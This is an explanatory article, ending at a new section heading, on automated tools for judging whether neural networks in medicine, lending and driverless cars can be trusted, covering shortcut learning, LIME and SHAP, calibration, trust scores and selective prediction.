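# Automated tools for assessing the trustworthiness of neural networks in critical domains, and what they leave unmeasured

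## Who needs to know whether a neural network can be trusted, and why is test accuracy not enough?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a chest X-ray or a loan application, into an output, such as the probability of pneumonia or of default. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It compares the network's outputs with the right answers for thousands of examples and repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

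Hospitals, banks and transport operators use neural networks in critical domains, where a wrong output can cause someone to lose their life, health, liberty or livelihood. They need some assurance before they rely on a network, and researchers have written many programs to provide it. Some score single predictions or check the reasons behind them. Others test what happens when the input changes slightly, and a few combine many measurements into one number. People usually quote a much simpler measurement first, accuracy on a test set, which is the share of right answers on examples that the developer held back from training. A model for a critical domain needs a good test score, but in several well-documented cases a model with a good score did much worse on inputs from a different source.

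### Why nobody can read the reasons off the weights

Experts can see how some statistical models reach their predictions. In a logistic regression for heart disease, each coefficient belongs to one named variable, so a cardiologist can see how much a year of age adds to the risk and object if the figure looks wrong. A weight deep inside a neural network doesn't correspond to a single named variable, because it multiplies the output of an earlier unit, which already mixes the outputs of many units before it.

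A network's size makes this problem worse. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested a network with 6,963,081 parameters on X-rays from three hospital systems. Guidelines for medical research ask authors to name every variable in a model and publish its coefficient. The paper calls this level of openness "fundamentally incompatible with deep learning", and a hospital that had all seven million parameters would understand the network no better.

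Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* that engineers conventionally validate a system by tracing each requirement through to a test of the finished system. This method no longer works for a neural network, because its developers supply example inputs and outputs instead of a written rule, and the training data partly replace the specification. Assessors therefore have to study the network mostly through its behavior.

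### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. Several later tool builders adopted the definition in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021), under which a system is trustworthy for a given person in a given context if it works properly in that context and the person would have good grounds for believing so. *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) summarises this as being "right for the right reasons".

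People's trust in a system does not always match its trustworthiness. Kästner and colleagues imagine a judge who relies heavily on a racist system for assessing defendants, and an elderly driver who distrusts a navigation system despite knowing that it works well. They argue that engineers should focus on trustworthiness first, partly because engineers control it. Marketing, habit and friends' opinions also affect whether people trust a product, and designers can do little about them.

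Under this definition, a new cancer detector may be trustworthy for the engineer who knows it in detail and untrustworthy for the oncologist who has no insight into it. Good evidence that the detector works can make it more trustworthy for the oncologist without any change to the weights. Most of the tools in this field exist to produce such evidence.

Kästner and colleagues deliberately left "works properly" vague. A hiring system has to be fair to count as working properly, they write, even if nobody put fairness in the specification. Public bodies have tried to define the phrase by listing the properties a system should have. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) reproduces the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's list, which runs from validity and safety through to privacy and fairness, and the seven requirements that a European Union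 expert group published in 2019. Such lists give an assessor properties to check, but don't set how much of each is enough or what to do when improving one worsens another. Kästner and colleagues conceded in 2021 that it was unclear how anyone could reliably measure trustworthiness.

### Who has to decide, and what they can see

Since the definition ties trustworthiness to a person, the evidence that will do depends on who is asking.

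The developer decides whether to release the network and has the most information about it: the weights, the training data, and as many test runs as the budget allows. Mattioli and colleagues want developers to begin by writing down an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which the system should work. For a car, these include weather, closed roads, and pedestrians or animals on the road. The developer then collects data to cover the whole domain. Thorough coverage is hard because so many conditions can influence a network's output. In the worst case, a valid demonstration might take millions of test samples.

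A hospital or a bank that buys a model sees far less, often little more than the vendor's figures. It has to decide whether the product will work on its own patients or borrowers. A well-studied example is the prediction of sepsis, which is organ failure brought on by infection. The software company Epic Systems released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Neither that model nor its successor is a neural network, but the buyer's problem is the same. Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Outside teams that tested Epic's first model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level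 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and measured AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own three sites. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37, even though each had already tuned the model on its own records. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the flagged encounters were sepsis. The health system that needs a threshold of 14 would miss many more cases if it used 37, and it could not learn this from a published AUC. Wong and colleagues remark that health systems commonly install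 such tools without validating them internally.

A regulator decides whether anyone may sell or operate the system, largely on evidence that the applicant produced. A patient or someone applying for parole needs to know whether the system's output about them is right and whether to contest it. Average accuracy over thousands of other people is poor evidence about one person's case, and the person affected can seldom run any tests.

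### What a test score can miss: the newsgroup classifier

All of these people tend to start from test accuracy. To measure it, the developer splits the available data at random, trains the model on one part, adjusts settings on another and tests the model on the rest. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot expose a quirk that runs through the whole dataset, because the random split puts the quirk in the test set too.

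*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives what has become the standard example. It describes a support vector machine, an older technique than today's neural networks, trained to tell messages in a Christianity newsgroup from messages in an atheism newsgroup. The classifier scored 94.0% on the test set, but its individual predictions relied on message-header words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the headers did not fully solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

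To see how this would affect accuracy in use, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class. The classifier got 57.3% of them right, where guessing would get 50%. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand. It did worse on the original test set, with 88.6%, but better on the web pages, with 69.0%. Anyone choosing between the two on test accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. To catch the problem, an assessment would have had to detect that the classifier was relying on words that had nothing to do with religion, which more test messages from the same newsgroups would not have shown.

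Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Neural networks are as prone to this as older models. Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, examined a network that sorts Amazon reviews into positive and negative. It correctly classified one review as negative, but its high confidence did not reveal that it was relying on words like "back", "the", "anything" and "through". When Tung and colleagues deleted some of these words, the network classified the review as positive, even though phrases such as "too slow" and "give up" were still there. They then inserted "back",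 "through" and "anything" into a favourable review without changing its meaning, and the output flipped to negative.

### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro and colleagues used their own explanation method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), to find out which words a classifier relied on. "Model-agnostic" means that the method can explain a model by running it, without access to its weights.

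Take one newsgroup message. LIME makes several thousand copies of it, each with a random selection of words deleted, and runs the classifier on every copy. It gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. Then it fits a simple linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, and allows the formula only a handful of words. The coefficient of each word is its attribution, a number for how strongly the word pushed this one output towards or away from the class. In symbols, LIME looks for

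$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the model, *g* a candidate formula, *L* the mismatch between them on the altered copies, π the weighting by closeness to the message *x*, and Ω a penalty for complexity. For images LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged limits to this method. No straight-line formula can approximate a model that behaves very irregularly even close to the example. The choice of building blocks also matters. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", a list of important patches can't explain why.

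Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a baseline plus one number per feature. Their method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output.

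An invented loan model shows how the division works. Suppose the average predicted risk of default is 0.30. With the applicant's income alone the expected prediction becomes 0.50, with the applicant's debts alone 0.40, and with both 0.80. If income comes first, it adds 0.20 and debt then adds 0.30. If debt comes first, it adds 0.10 and income adds 0.40. SHAP averages over the two orders, so income gets 0.30 and debt 0.20, and together they account for the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.80. The general formula does the same for any number of features:

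$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *v(S)* is the model's expected output given only the features in *S*, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division meets all three of these conditions. The attributions must add up to the model's output; a missing feature must get zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall. LIME sets its weighting by rule of thumb and can violate the first or third condition. The proof is less useful in practice than it seems, because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so programs estimate SHAP values instead of computing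 them exactly. The common shortcut assumes that the features are independent of one another, which is not true of income and debt, for example. LIME and SHAP can therefore give different numbers for the same prediction, and the theorem can't be used to tell how far a given estimate is from the exact values.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Many researchers had confused the two, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds reasonable but has little to do with how the model works. This may be the worst case, because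 the judge mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning and acts on it.

The newsgroup example was the opposite. The explanation was implausible, since "posting" is an absurd reason for calling somebody an atheist. But it also seems to have been faithful, because removing words of that kind raised accuracy on the web pages by nearly twelve points. The explanation was useful because it looked wrong and so revealed the fault. A method that altered its explanations to make them look more plausible would have hidden it.

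Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful to the model. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to accept the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its prediction.

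Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that any method would be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They wanted faithfulness to be judged by degree for each task, rather than as a yes or no. Six years later, researchers still cannot directly observe how a network reaches its output, so they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the conclusions from these tests vary across tasks and models, and calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

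### A pneumonia network and the hospital it could recognise

Anyone who looked could see the stray words in the newsgroup messages, but the giveaway on an X-ray may be something no radiologist would think to check.

Zech and colleagues trained their pneumonia network on images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The Indiana figure is rough, because only 39 of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia, but the drop was statistically significant.

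Much of the higher score had little to do with lungs. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, gets an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image alone, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each hospital. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping the corner would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

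This showed that the information was available, but not that pneumonia networks use it. To test whether they do, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% had pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. The test score rose while the network got worse at detecting pneumonia in Indiana, which is direct evidence of a shortcut.

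An assessment would have had to detect that the output depended on where the image came from. Separate scores for each hospital would have raised the suspicion, and images from a hospital that had contributed no training data would have confirmed it. Testing at outside hospitals can still miss some shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network could learn to spot the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a shortcut built on common medical practice might hold up well from hospital to hospital, but it would still fail emergency department patients who have not yet had the tube inserted.

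The problem has persisted since 2018. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest X-ray models, lists hospital markers, patients' age and sex, and devices such as pacemakers among the known sources of shortcuts. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, a review from the same year, cites a model for detecting tears in the aorta whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital and recovered only to 0.74 after retuning on local data. Neither shortcuts nor large drops in performance are inevitable, though. *External validation of a top-ranked model* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) mentions a review in which 81% of algorithms did worse on outside data, but the network tested in the paper itself held up. That network, which looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans, reached an AUC of 0.94 on 1,038 patients in Dresden.

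Even there, the headline figure of 0.94 hid a weakness in detecting small clots. The network missed none of the 136 patients with clots in the main arteries, but it missed 45 of the 72 whose clots lay only in the smallest branches. Its developers had trained it for a competition that did not concentrate on such small clots, so the misses are not surprising, but a hospital that bought it on the strength of the headline figure would still want to know about them. The original labels also contained errors. When a radiologist re-examined 17 supposed false alarms, five turned out to be real clots missed in the original labelling. To catch both problems, an assessment would have had to break the results down by type of clot and check the labels before counting the errors.

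### Driverless cars: a good average and a closed road

An average can hide a weak spot in transport too. In a hypothetical case, a company's driverless taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance. Several of the taxis then enter a stretch of freeway that is closed for construction, but hit nothing. A regulator has to decide whether the taxis may keep using freeways.

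The company's injury record would not help with that decision. A car that enters a closed road and hits nothing doesn't add to the count of injury crashes, even if this happens every week. Closures also make up a small part of all driving, so even a serious weakness there can fail to show up in an average over hundreds of millions of miles. The regulator is asking about the whole vehicle in a particular situation, and the fault may lie in any part of it, including parts that aren't neural networks.

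In 2022, Mattioli and colleagues gave closed roads as one example of the conditions that belong in a car's operational design domain. To find out in advance whether cars would wrongly enter closed freeways, an assessor would have to test them at closures, including some with police vehicles across the lanes, and count every wrong entry as a failure, even if no one was hurt.

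## Can a tool tell which single predictions to trust?

Average accuracy is poor evidence of whether a prediction about one patient's scan is right, so several tools score each prediction. If the high-scoring predictions are nearly always right, a hospital can act on them and have a doctor check the rest. The simplest score needs no extra software because the classifier already produces it.

### Confidence and calibration

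The last layer of a classifier gives each possible class a raw number. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$S_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* is the raw number for a class and *T* is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a chest X-ray network gives 4 to pneumonia, 2 to heart failure and 0 to a healthy chest. Softmax turns these into 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The network outputs pneumonia with a confidence of 0.867.

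The formula does not guarantee that an answer with a confidence of 0.867 has an 86.7% chance of being right. To check, a developer collects many predictions with a confidence near 0.867 and counts how many were right. If about 87% were, and confidence also matches accuracy at other levels, the network is well calibrated. If only 70% were, it is overconfident. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier findings that raw confidence is poorly calibrated. A common repair is to raise the temperature to the value that best matches confidence to accuracy on held-out cases. At *T* = 2, the confidence in pneumonia drops to 0.665, though pneumonia still comes first.

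Good calibration may still not help the hospital decide which predictions to check. A network that is right 80% of the time and gives every case a confidence of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who has time to check only one case in five can't use its scores to choose which. For that, the scores have to rank right answers above wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that recalibration usually doesn't change the ranking, at least when there are only two classes. Confidence also doesn't separate predictions made for good reasons from those made for bad ones, as the Amazon review classifier showed.

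### Inputs unlike the training data

Softmax outputs always add up to 1, so a network trained on handwritten digits has to split that total among the ten digits even when it is shown a photograph of a shoe. It may well give one digit a high score. Calibrating the network on more images of digits does not prevent this, because none of those images show shoes.

In *PaTAS*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025) measured how well confidence picks out such inputs. They trained a network on digits and then mixed in pictures of clothing. The AUC, here the probability that a random digit gets a higher confidence than a random garment, was 0.883. They also damaged some digits by replacing randomly chosen pixels with random values. The AUC for telling damaged digits from clean ones was only 0.631.

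Two popular ways of estimating uncertainty did no better on the damaged digits. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input many times, switching off a different random set of the network's units each time, and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. With 30 runs, it scored 0.936 on clothing and 0.621 on the damaged digits. Evidential deep learning trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class, and a low total signals uncertainty. It scored 0.883 on clothing and 0.547 on the damaged digits.

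The damage barely reduced the network's accuracy, though, and softmax confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.974. Predicting errors is a different task from detecting unusual inputs. A hospital may want to do both, because a scanner that has started to produce odd images needs attention even if the network's predictions are still accurate.

A much simpler check, which compares each pixel with the values that pixel took in the training images, did best at detecting unusual inputs. It separated both clothing and damaged digits from clean digits almost perfectly. But when Ouattara and colleagues swapped the roles, training on clothing and mixing in digits, its AUC was 0.481, slightly worse than guessing, because the pixels of a digit stay within the range that clothing pictures already cover. The check was also close to guessing on damaged photographs of traffic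 signs, with an AUC of 0.545, because the same pixel varies so much between photographs. An engineer can find this out in advance by looking at how much each pixel varies in the training data.

### Comparing a case with its neighbours

Jiang and colleagues instead compared each prediction with the most similar training examples. Their trust score requires the labelled training data, the new case and the predicted class. It does not need the network's weights, although it can use the network's internal values to measure similarity.

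The tool first tidies the training data. Within each class it discards a chosen fraction of the examples, the ones with the fewest close neighbours, since these may be outliers. It then measures how far the new case is from the nearest remaining example of the predicted class, and how far from the nearest example of any other class. The trust score is the ratio of the two:

$$\xi=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

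Suppose the network predicts pneumonia for an X-ray at distance 2 from the nearest pneumonia case and distance 6 from the nearest healthy one. The score is 6/2, or 3. If the network had predicted a healthy chest, the score would have been 2/6, or one third, a warning that the X-ray is closer to a case from the other class. The score has no upper limit and is not a probability, so users have to find a sensible threshold by experiment.

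Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and under certain assumptions about how the classes are distributed, a high score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for the same inputs. Even that ideal classifier makes mistakes where the classes overlap, so the theorem doesn't show that a high-scoring prediction is probably correct.

The tests of the trust score used five standard datasets with fairly few input features, and covered neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions. Each method ranked the test cases and was judged by how many of its top-ranked predictions were right and how many of its bottom-ranked ones were wrong. The trust score consistently beat confidence, though in a separate test on digits its lead shrank as the network became more accurate.

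The trust score's advantage over plain confidence mostly disappeared on images. The score brought little or no improvement for networks that were right more than 93% of the time at recognising handwritten digits, house numbers and small colour photographs in ten classes. The test on a harder set with 100 classes, where the network was right 70% of the time, was "essentially a negative result". Using different layers of the network to measure distance made little difference. Medical scans are usually much larger images, so a hospital has little reason to assume that the trust score will beat plain confidence on them.

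*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes a later tool, NeighborAgg, that adjusts the classifier's confidence. It uses both the classifier's output and nearby examples, and the adjustment depends on how tightly those examples cluster around the case.

Both tools inherit flaws in the training data. Two X-rays can be close together because the lungs look alike or because they came from the same hospital. If Zech and colleagues had applied a trust score to their pneumonia network, an X-ray from Mount Sinai might have been closest to other Mount Sinai X-rays, a third of which were labelled as pneumonia. The prediction could then have received a high score even though it had little to do with the lungs.

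### NetTrustScore and the reward for overconfidence

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, started from how people judge one another. (This is a different team from the Wong and colleagues who studied sepsis.) They asked how much we trust someone who gives wrong answers with great confidence, or right answers hesitantly. Their answer was "less" in both cases, and they cite psychology experiments that point the same way. They turned this into a formula called question-answer trust:

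$$Q=\begin{cases}C^{\alpha} & \text{if the answer is right}\\(1-C)^{\beta} & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

*C* is the softmax confidence, and the exponents control how much confidence raises the score of a right answer and lowers the score of a wrong one. The team set both exponents to 1, so at a confidence of 0.9 a right answer scores 0.9 and a wrong one scores 0.1.

The formula needs to know whether the answer is right, so it can't score a new patient's scan. What it can do is grade a network on a labelled test set. NetTrustScore is the average over all classes, and despite its name it covers only confidence and correctness, unlike combined trust scores that bring in properties such as fairness. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski applied it to four image-recognition networks, using 2,500 photographs from the ImageNet collection:

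| Network | Right answers | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

The score ranks the networks in the same order as accuracy does. ResNet-50 comes first even though it was the most confident of the networks when wrong, which the formula should penalise. Over all its answers, its average confidence was about 81%, and it was right about 76% of the time.

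An overconfident model can have higher average question-answer trust than a perfectly calibrated one with the same accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident averages 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. A model that is also right 90% of the time but always 90% confident is perfectly calibrated, yet it averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

This happens at any accuracy above one half. For a model that is right with probability *p* and always has confidence *c*, the average is

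$$pc+(1-p)(1-c)=(1-p)+(2p-1)\,c$$

When *p* is greater than 0.5, the coefficient of *c* is positive, so the score rises with *c* until it equals the accuracy at *c* = 1. A vendor could therefore raise a network's NetTrustScore by inflating the network's confidence without correcting any of its answers.

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski suggest a larger β for clinical uses, where confident mistakes are dangerous, but this doesn't fix the problem. With β = 2, the overconfident model scores 0.891 and the calibrated one 0.811. The overconfident model's score for wrong answers was already close to zero, so a harsher penalty can barely lower it. The Brier score, a much older measure from weather forecasting, squares the gap between the confidence and the outcome. Subtracting that squared gap from 1, so that higher is better, gives the calibrated model 0.910 and the overconfident one 0.902.

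The method is more useful for finding weak spots. Scores for the classes "screen" and "monitor" were low in all four networks, and scores for "teapot" varied a lot between networks. A developer could use these scores to decide which images to examine first.

Other researchers have used the single number to measure trustworthiness. In *Airway Skill Assessment with Spatiotemporal Attention Mechanisms Using Human Gaze*, Ainam, Rahul and colleagues (2025) built a network that uses video of trainees putting a breathing tube into a manikin to classify each attempt as successful or not. They had 454 recordings from 18 people. Adding data on where the trainee was looking raised the score for successful attempts from 0.741 to 0.906, while the score for unsuccessful ones fell from 0.943 to 0.935. They concluded that gaze data made the network more trustworthy, and used 0.8 as the threshold without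 explaining why. Accuracy also rose, from 89.8% to 93.2%, so part of the gain may be real. But with both exponents set to 1, as they were here, greater confidence alone could account for some of the rest.

### Checking for a face, a hand and legs

A driverless car cannot wait for someone to supply the right answer. Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, designed a check that runs while the system is in use. Engineers first list features that an object of each class should have. For a person, the team chose a face, a palm and legs. Separate detectors search the image for these features, and the tool checks whether they fall inside the box that the main network has drawn around the supposed person. The score for a box is

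$$TS=\sum_z \beta_z\,a_z\,R_z$$

where *R* is the area in which feature *z* overlaps the box, *a* is 1 if the overlap reaches a set limit (70% in the tests) and 0 otherwise, and β is a weight, which the team left at 1 for every feature. One attraction is that an operator can see the reason for a low score, for example that the tool found no legs.

Ghobrial and colleagues tested this on the object detector YOLOv5 with two image collections, INRIA (902 images) and COCO (328,000). They mainly measured precision, the share of detections that were people. Compared with relying on confidence, the new score improved precision by about 40% when the confidence threshold was low, by nothing when it was high, and by about 20% on average. An operator who already accepts only very confident detections would therefore gain little. The results also depended heavily on the choice of features. With the face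 alone, the method did worse than confidence on a measure that also counts missed people, and it did better only after the team added legs.

The COCO result may overstate how well the method works, because the team trained its leg detector on the lower halves of people in COCO. The researchers acknowledge that the feature detectors are also neural networks, so they too can fail on unfamiliar scenes. A pedestrian seen from behind with their hands in their pockets shows neither a face nor a palm. Because the score adds up areas, someone far away gets a lower score than the same person close up. For a car, dismissing a real pedestrian is far worse than braking for a shadow. The team proposed a second score to warn of missed people, based on the total area of all the low-confidence boxes in a frame, but it improved precision by only about 5% on average.

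### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 0.5 can describe two very different situations. A doctor may have seen 98 similar patients, half of whom had pneumonia, or may never have seen a similar patient at all. Subjective logic keeps these apart by replacing the single probability with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Given *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against it,

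$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

*W* is a constant, usually 2, that keeps the uncertainty above zero. The doctor with 49 patients on each side has a belief of 0.49, a disbelief of 0.49 and an uncertainty of 0.02. The doctor with no experience has a belief of 0, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 1.

In 2020 Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan applied this idea to neural networks with DeepTrust, which combines opinions about the training data into an opinion about the network. Somebody has to supply the opinions about the data first. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski noted that DeepTrust's developers had only tried it on small networks. Ouattara and colleagues add that the calculation is specified for a single layer and mixes two operations that subjective logic defines for different kinds of things. DeepTrust has no public code, so it is hard to compare with its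 successors.

PaTAS, the system that Ouattara and colleagues built, extends the calculation to any number of layers. It starts with an opinion about each input feature and each training label, which an engineer can supply or a program can estimate from the data. During training it also forms an opinion about every weight. Small corrections to a weight count in its favour and large ones count against it, on the theory that a weight that keeps needing large corrections has poor support in the data. When the network makes a prediction, a parallel structure with the same layout combines the opinions. At each unit it discounts the opinion about every incoming value by the opinion about the corresponding weight, and then averages the results:

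$$T_{\text{unit}}=\bigoplus_i\;T_{\text{weight }i}\otimes T_{\text{input }i}$$

where ⊗ stands for discounting and ⊕ for averaging. The final opinion is about whether the prediction rests on reliable data and weights. Its developers are clear that it is not the probability of a right answer.

In a poisoning experiment, the team tampered with a third of the training digits, adding a small patch in the corner and swapping the labels of sixes and nines. The trained network still recognised 98.0% of clean threes and 97.6% of clean sixes, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. PaTAS did give a warning, with a belief of 0.884 for the threes and only 0.503 for the sixes. However, sixes with the patch also got 0.503, and the network misread 99% of those. The low belief therefore marks the whole class as suspect without separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

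In that experiment, the researchers had specified which pixels and labels PaTAS should treat as untrustworthy. When they instead used the pixel check described above to estimate the opinions about the inputs, the gap between threes and sixes remained, and the check alone separated patched images from clean ones perfectly. When they fitted the check to the poisoned images, as a developer unaware of the poisoning would, its AUC fell to 0.73 for one class and 0.67 for the other.

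PaTAS can also audit training data. With 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 94.7%, while belief dropped from 0.998 to 0.682. With half the labels wrong, belief was still 0.681, so it can be used to detect wrong labels but not to estimate how many there are. The absolute values mean little. On a breast cancer dataset with clean data, belief was 0.88 or 0.62 depending on where the team set the threshold between small and large corrections. Ouattara and colleagues therefore recommend setting a reference level for each network and looking for drops.

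The developers report that the full tool was slightly worse at spotting unfamiliar inputs than the pixel check it uses as one of its own inputs, scoring 0.975 against 1.000 on images of clothing. It is particularly good at finding damage done during training. But it needs the corrections made during training, so a hospital that buys a finished network cannot run it without help from the network's developer.

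### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

To use any of these scores on live cases, an operator sets a threshold, accepts the predictions that score above it and passes the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. They judge a score by how steadily the error rate among accepted predictions falls as the operator accepts fewer of them.

Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, tested this on small patches of lymph-node tissue that might contain breast cancer. Their network trained on patches from three hospitals, and the test patches came from another hospital that had contributed nothing to training. To score a patch, their method searches for the smallest change Δ*x* that would make the network almost certain of the class *y* it has already predicted:

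$$\min_{\Delta x}\;L(x+\Delta x,\,y)+\lambda\lVert\Delta x\rVert_1$$

*L* is the network's error on class *y*, and the second term keeps the change small. The score is the similarity between the original and altered patches in the network's last layer. A patch that was already typical of its class changes little, so it scores highly.

With every prediction accepted, the network was right on 83.5% of the patches. Accuracy rose to 88.3% for the 60% of patches that the new method scored highest, and to 93.5% for the top 20%. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy was erratic, at 85.2% for all patches, 81.9% for the top 40% and 87.0% for the top 20%. But Monte Carlo dropout did better than the new method when 80% of patches were accepted, with 87.8% accuracy against 85.9%. That comparison matters because few hospitals would want to buy a system that leaves most of the work to staff.

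Even 93.5% accuracy is modest when the tool accepts so few patches. The hospital would send four patches in five to a pathologist and still get about 13 wrong answers in every 200 it accepted. On these patches, Harikumar and Rana compared their score only with dropout, so ordinary softmax confidence might have done as well. The search also takes several seconds per patch on a powerful graphics processor, and a full slide can contain thousands of patches. Harikumar and Rana rule out real-time use.

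Pathology researchers have also used neighbour-based trust scores to decide which slides need a second look. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 studies, recommends such scores for flagging slides unlike anything in the training set. Jiang and colleagues' ratio is not ideal for this. A slide at distances 50 and 55 from the two nearest classes gets the same score, 1.1, as one at distances 2 and 2.2, though the first is unfamiliar and the second only borderline. Looking at the distances as well would help laboratories catch unfamiliar slides.

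Thresholds also transfer poorly between sites and scanners, so Innani and colleagues advise laboratories to set them separately for each, much as health systems using Epic's sepsis model needed different alarm levels. They also suggest checking whether low scores coincide with known errors and with cases on which pathologists disagree. They recommend examining low-scoring slides alongside an attribution map, which may show whether the network relied on the tissue or on an artefact such as a pen mark. But they warn that a prediction driven by an artefact can also get a high trust score, and this procedure would not flag that slide for review.

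## Can a tool check that a prediction was made for good reasons?

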